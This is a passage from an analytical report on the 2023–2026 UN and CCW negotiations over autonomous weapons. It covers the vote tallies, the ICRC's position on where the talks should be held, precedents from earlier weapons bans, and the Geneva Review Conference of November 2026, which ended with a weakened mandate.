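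On 25 August Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their joint call "with even greater urgency", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. In 2023 they had described the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral line that states must not cross, and they now warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing" it. The Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted that they still had not asked for a blanket ban.

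The ICRC sent the committee another working paper on 1 October, and Gisel delivered its *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026) on 14 October. The committee approved that year's resolution with 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), seven more than in 2025. Despite this support, the Review Conference in Geneva failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, which the ICRC (2026) regretted on 20 November.

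### How states voted

Each resolution faces two votes, first in the committee and then in the full Assembly. The figures are for, against and abstaining.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
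| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – |

In all six votes from 2023 to 2025, between 90 and 93 percent of the states taking part were in favour. The number of votes in favour fell in the committee and rose in the full Assembly over that period, almost entirely because the number of delegations voting changed.

The list of states opposing the resolutions changed more than the vote total did. India voted against the 2023 resolution, but in the full Assembly in 2025 it neither opposed the text nor abstained. Israel abstained in 2023 and voted no in 2025. China and Türkiye abstained in the full Assembly in both years.

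The United States made the most important switch, voting for the resolution in 2023 and against it in 2025. In 2023 it told the committee that it would not support a parallel process outside the CCW. The 2025 resolution created no such process and left the drafting in Geneva, so a preference for the CCW cannot explain the change. The vote may have had little to do with autonomous weapons. On the same day the United States opposed the resolution on military AI and, joined only by Israel, one on preventing an arms race in outer space.

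States also voted separately on individual paragraphs of the 2025 text, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the results. In the full Assembly, the paragraph on completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations" passed by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions. No other paragraph put to a separate vote met as much opposition. It received fewer votes in favour than the whole resolution partly because 20 fewer states voted on it. The paragraph that noted Guterres's calls for a binding treaty passed by 140 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, and no state voted against the paragraph that praised the ICRC's contributions.

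In 2023 Russia and others objected mainly to moving discussion of autonomous weapons out of Geneva. In 2025 five states voted against a paragraph that kept it there, which suggests that at least some opponents do not want negotiations in any forum.

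## Does the ICRC want the talks moved out of the CCW?

The ICRC did not ask for a move in any of its main statements before the Review Conference of November 2026. For several years it left the choice of forum to governments, then expressed a preference for the CCW in June 2026. But it did not rule out other routes, and some of its allies have wanted to try one since the conference failed to open treaty negotiations.

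### The ICRC's statements on forum

In its 2021 position, the ICRC supported states' efforts to agree on limits and gave the CCW talks as an example. After that year's Review Conference failed, the ICRC used broader wording. *Autonomous weapons* (2022), an ICRC statement issued after the GGE's July session, asked governments for "immediate, concrete steps at the international level", which could mean almost any forum.

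In a 2023 statement after a GGE meeting, the ICRC cited events outside the convention as signs of political will. Ibero-American leaders had endorsed a call for urgent treaty negotiations, the Netherlands and South Korea had held a summit in The Hague, and Luxembourg had hosted a conference. None of these meetings was set up to write a treaty, so the ICRC was probably citing them to press governments in Geneva.

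The joint call of October 2023 listed three UN bodies without choosing between them. The ICRC's March 2024 submission described the treaty in detail but did not name a venue, so governments could use its clauses in any forum. According to a report from the RCRC Conference (2022), a panellist at a Red Cross workshop said that a few states developing autonomous weapons had kept the CCW from moving towards negotiations, and questioned whether it could fulfil its humanitarian role. The ICRC did not adopt this view as policy.

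By 2025 the ICRC had a practical reason to prefer Geneva, because the GGE had a draft, known as the rolling text. In a speech that year, the ICRC described it as "taking shape as a sound basis for negotiations".

The ICRC made its preference for the CCW explicit in its June 2026 advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. It asked governments to strengthen the rolling text, to reaffirm the urgency of negotiations through a First Committee resolution, and to use the Review Conference to "launch negotiations on a new Protocol". Under this plan, the General Assembly would apply political pressure while the CCW parties negotiated.

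### The case for another forum

The obvious reason to move the talks out of the CCW is that a government can veto a meeting as well as a draft. Reaching Critical Will says states have refused to confirm the rules of procedure, blocked observers and insisted on meeting informally. The parties also struggled to find a country willing to chair their 2025 annual meeting, and Stop Killer Robots reported that the meeting was cut from three days to half an hour of administrative decisions.

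A General Assembly process would include states outside the CCW, as Indonesia wanted in 2023. It could also cover the security and ethical questions that Austria has promoted in New York, although Austria presents the discussions there as helping the CCW talks in Geneva.

The ICRC might also get a better treaty outside the CCW. The GGE's 2026 draft had no ban on anti-personnel systems, and under the consensus rule a single opponent can keep one out. If states could vote, opponents would need the support of other states. But few of the governments that replied to the Secretary-General in 2024 mentioned such a ban, so the ICRC would also have to persuade many governments.

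Talks could move outside the CCW in two ways. The General Assembly can vote to convene a negotiating conference, which gives the talks UN backing but also lets every opponent take part. Alternatively, a group of governments can start a stand-alone process and invite those who share its aim. This is usually quicker, but the organisers have to find the money and attract enough countries for the result to matter.

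### The case for the CCW

In the 2023 debate, Russia, China, India, the United States and Australia all wanted to keep the subject in the CCW. Some of them did not want a treaty at all, so they had an obvious interest in a forum where they could block one. But their main argument, a serious one, is that a treaty on autonomous weapons will achieve little if the countries that build most of them ignore it. Those countries do attend the CCW, often with military and technical experts.

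Many supporters of a treaty also wanted to keep the talks in the CCW. By August 2026 more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Starting again elsewhere could mean that a small foreign ministry had to send the same two or three people to a second set of meetings.

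The argument about military powers has a weakness, however, because CCW parties accept each protocol separately. Russia or the United States could spend years weakening a protocol in negotiations and then decline to join it, leaving the other parties with the weaker text. Including these governments in the talks is valuable only if it makes them more likely to accept the result.

### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

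In its June paper, the ICRC cites several bans as successes, including those on blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Of these three, only the ban on blinding lasers was negotiated in the CCW.

The ICRC held expert meetings on blinding lasers from 1989 to 1991, and states banned the weapons in a CCW protocol in October 1995. China, Russia and the United States joined it. The protocol is the best evidence that the CCW can produce a ban that major powers accept, and can do so before a weapon has spread. But the case was unusually easy, because no army depended on blinding lasers and the United States had dropped its opposition shortly before the conference. The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armed forces kept their rangefinders and laser-guided bombs. Governments that are buying autonomous drones in large numbers would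 have to give up more.

States tried to deal with landmines through the CCW before negotiating a ban outside it. The ICRC called for a complete ban in 1994 and began an advertising campaign in 1995, but in May 1996 the CCW parties agreed only on tighter restrictions. That October, Canada challenged governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 and sign a ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed voting, and the ICRC took part as an observer. In December 1997, 122 states signed it.

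The case of cluster munitions is closer to the present one. In November 2006 the ICRC asked for a treaty against inaccurate and unreliable cluster munitions, and that month the CCW's Review Conference failed to open negotiations on one. Norway immediately announced its own process. The ICRC hosted an expert meeting for governments in Montreux the following April, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The CCW parties kept working on a separate protocol until 2011, then gave up. The ICRC had criticised their draft because it would have permitted weapons that the Dublin treaty prohibited.

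In both cases the ICRC tried the CCW first and then worked with the governments that took the talks elsewhere. Canada led that move on landmines and Norway led it on cluster munitions, rather than the ICRC. It is unclear which country would lead it on autonomous weapons, although Austria is an obvious candidate.

China, Russia and the United States have never joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Supporters reply that both treaties made the weapons harder to defend in public and reduced their use and trade even among countries that stayed outside. That effect depended partly on photographs and hospital records of people maimed by the weapons. Similar pressure against autonomous weapons would be harder to build while investigators can rarely show that a particular strike was autonomous.

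The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the ICRC supported, is a precedent for negotiating through the General Assembly. The Assembly voted to open negotiations, and 122 states adopted the text less than a year later. No nuclear-armed state took part. A process that no state can veto can therefore move very fast, but the states that have the weapons may not join it.

### From the renewed appeal to the Review Conference

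By March 2026 the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, expected states to miss Guterres's deadline for a treaty, ThePrint reported. The renewed joint call of 25 August accordingly no longer asked states to complete a treaty that year. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that negotiations "must begin now" and credited both the General Assembly and the GGE with important groundwork. They called the Review Conference "the clearest path available" for states to decide to negotiate, a preference they had not expressed in 2023. This wording does not rule out other paths, but they added that the work of the past three years "must not be lost", which is mainly an argument for building on the Geneva draft.

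The ICRC made the same case in New York. In September it co-sponsored a forum there with six governments, the UN human rights office and two private organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Ministers and UN officials at the forum called for negotiations to begin at the Review Conference, as the institute noted in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

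That same month the GGE finished its work with a report that Magnus Løvold, who follows arms talks for the newsletter *Spoiler Alert*, called "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He blames the two countries for gradually weakening it. This damaged the ICRC's strategy, because its case for the CCW had rested largely on the draft. In August the ICRC had still been asking the group to add two clauses.

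The ICRC continued its appeals up to and during the conference. On 12 November the ICRC (2026) published a statement in which Spoljaric urged states to ensure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines", and a day later it issued its recommendations to the conference. On 18 November, in the statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it warned that states had to act now to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

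### Five days in Geneva

Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights and blocked the conference's opening on 16 November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week. Deen's source was Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official giving his personal views. Rauf also said that many delegations now regard the EU as disruptive and hypocritical because it speaks strongly about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza and the attacks on Iran.

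Guterres asked the delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as reported in UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). A proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028 had the support of a clear majority early in the week, and a dozen states wanted to do it in one year. Løvold's account shows how little of the proposal survived:

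| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
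| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Delegates also argued about what the protocol would do. By Thursday evening, the protocol's main purpose was to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This resembled the approach in the draft articles by the United States and its allies, and it would have left little room for the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel systems.

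Nobody seemed to know what Friday's "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols attached. Overnight the majority made further concessions to win over Russia and the United States, including offering an instrument with both "binding and non-binding elements". The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Russia also reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", and both expressions were dropped.

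Løvold links the last deletions specifically to Russia and says less about the American objections. Haski (2026), in *L'impossibilité d'interdire les robots tueurs, un échec de l'humanité*, blames Israel as well as Russia and the United States. The majority also accepted a weak text rather than none, which is understandable after so many years of work, but it rewarded the delegation that held out longest.

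The parties will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Its legal force is undecided, and any party can still veto it. The Swiss news agency ATS (2026) was relatively positive, reporting that the parties had agreed to develop an international framework even though a binding accord remained out of reach. Ziegler (2026) was less impressed in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The new mandate is a small advance on paper, since the GGE previously had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" and now has to elaborate the instrument itself. This seems unlikely to make much difference as long as Russia refuses to call the work a negotiation.

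### After the conference

The ICRC regretted this result in a statement dated 20 November, a day before the talks ended, but updated on the 21st. It also renewed its call for legally binding rules, which it could address to any forum.

On 24 November Spoljaric (2026) told a Security Council debate on technology and conflict that humans must keep control over the fighting, whatever weapons or methods armies use. That principle doesn't depend on where states hold the talks. Guterres told the same meeting that killer robots "must have no place in our future". UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) noted that around 100 countries had pushed for negotiations in Geneva without success.

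The ICRC has thus given no clear sign that it has changed its position on where the talks should be held. It has reason to move slowly, because it will want to be heard in the CCW talks of 2027 and 2028, and a public break with the convention could weaken its influence with the military powers before any government has offered an alternative.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, has already urged frustrated states to move the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". The General Assembly fits that description, but its First Committee had finished voting on its 2026 drafts before the Geneva conference opened. A mandate to negotiate would normally have to wait until the committee's next session in October 2027. Løvold also concluded that governments serious about new rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Rauf expected states to be more patient. He thought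 a stand-alone process like the one on cluster munitions would depend on whether the next two years in the CCW produce anything, and on whether the majority has the will to leave if they don't.

Campaigners have made this threat before. When the 2021 Review Conference failed, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, compared the situation to the one that had led to the mine and cluster munition treaties. Governments nevertheless continued the talks in the GGE for the next five years.

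Stop Killer Robots had proposed a less drastic option in August, in case the conference failed. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, at least 65 of them, the Secretary-General must convene a conference open to every state. The campaign considered starting negotiations more important than the choice of forum, and thought one year of them would be enough.

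The 66 CCW parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate would just exceed this threshold. But some of them may have been willing to negotiate only if Russia and the United States also took part, and the majority would be lost if two withdrew their support. The convention is also unclear about whether such a conference could adopt a protocol by vote. It provides for agreement "with the full participation of all States represented", which opponents would presumably read as requiring consensus. Even so, the route would avoid the veto on starting negotiations, include states outside the CCW and use the Geneva draft. The ICRC could support it without withdrawing its request for a new CCW protocol.
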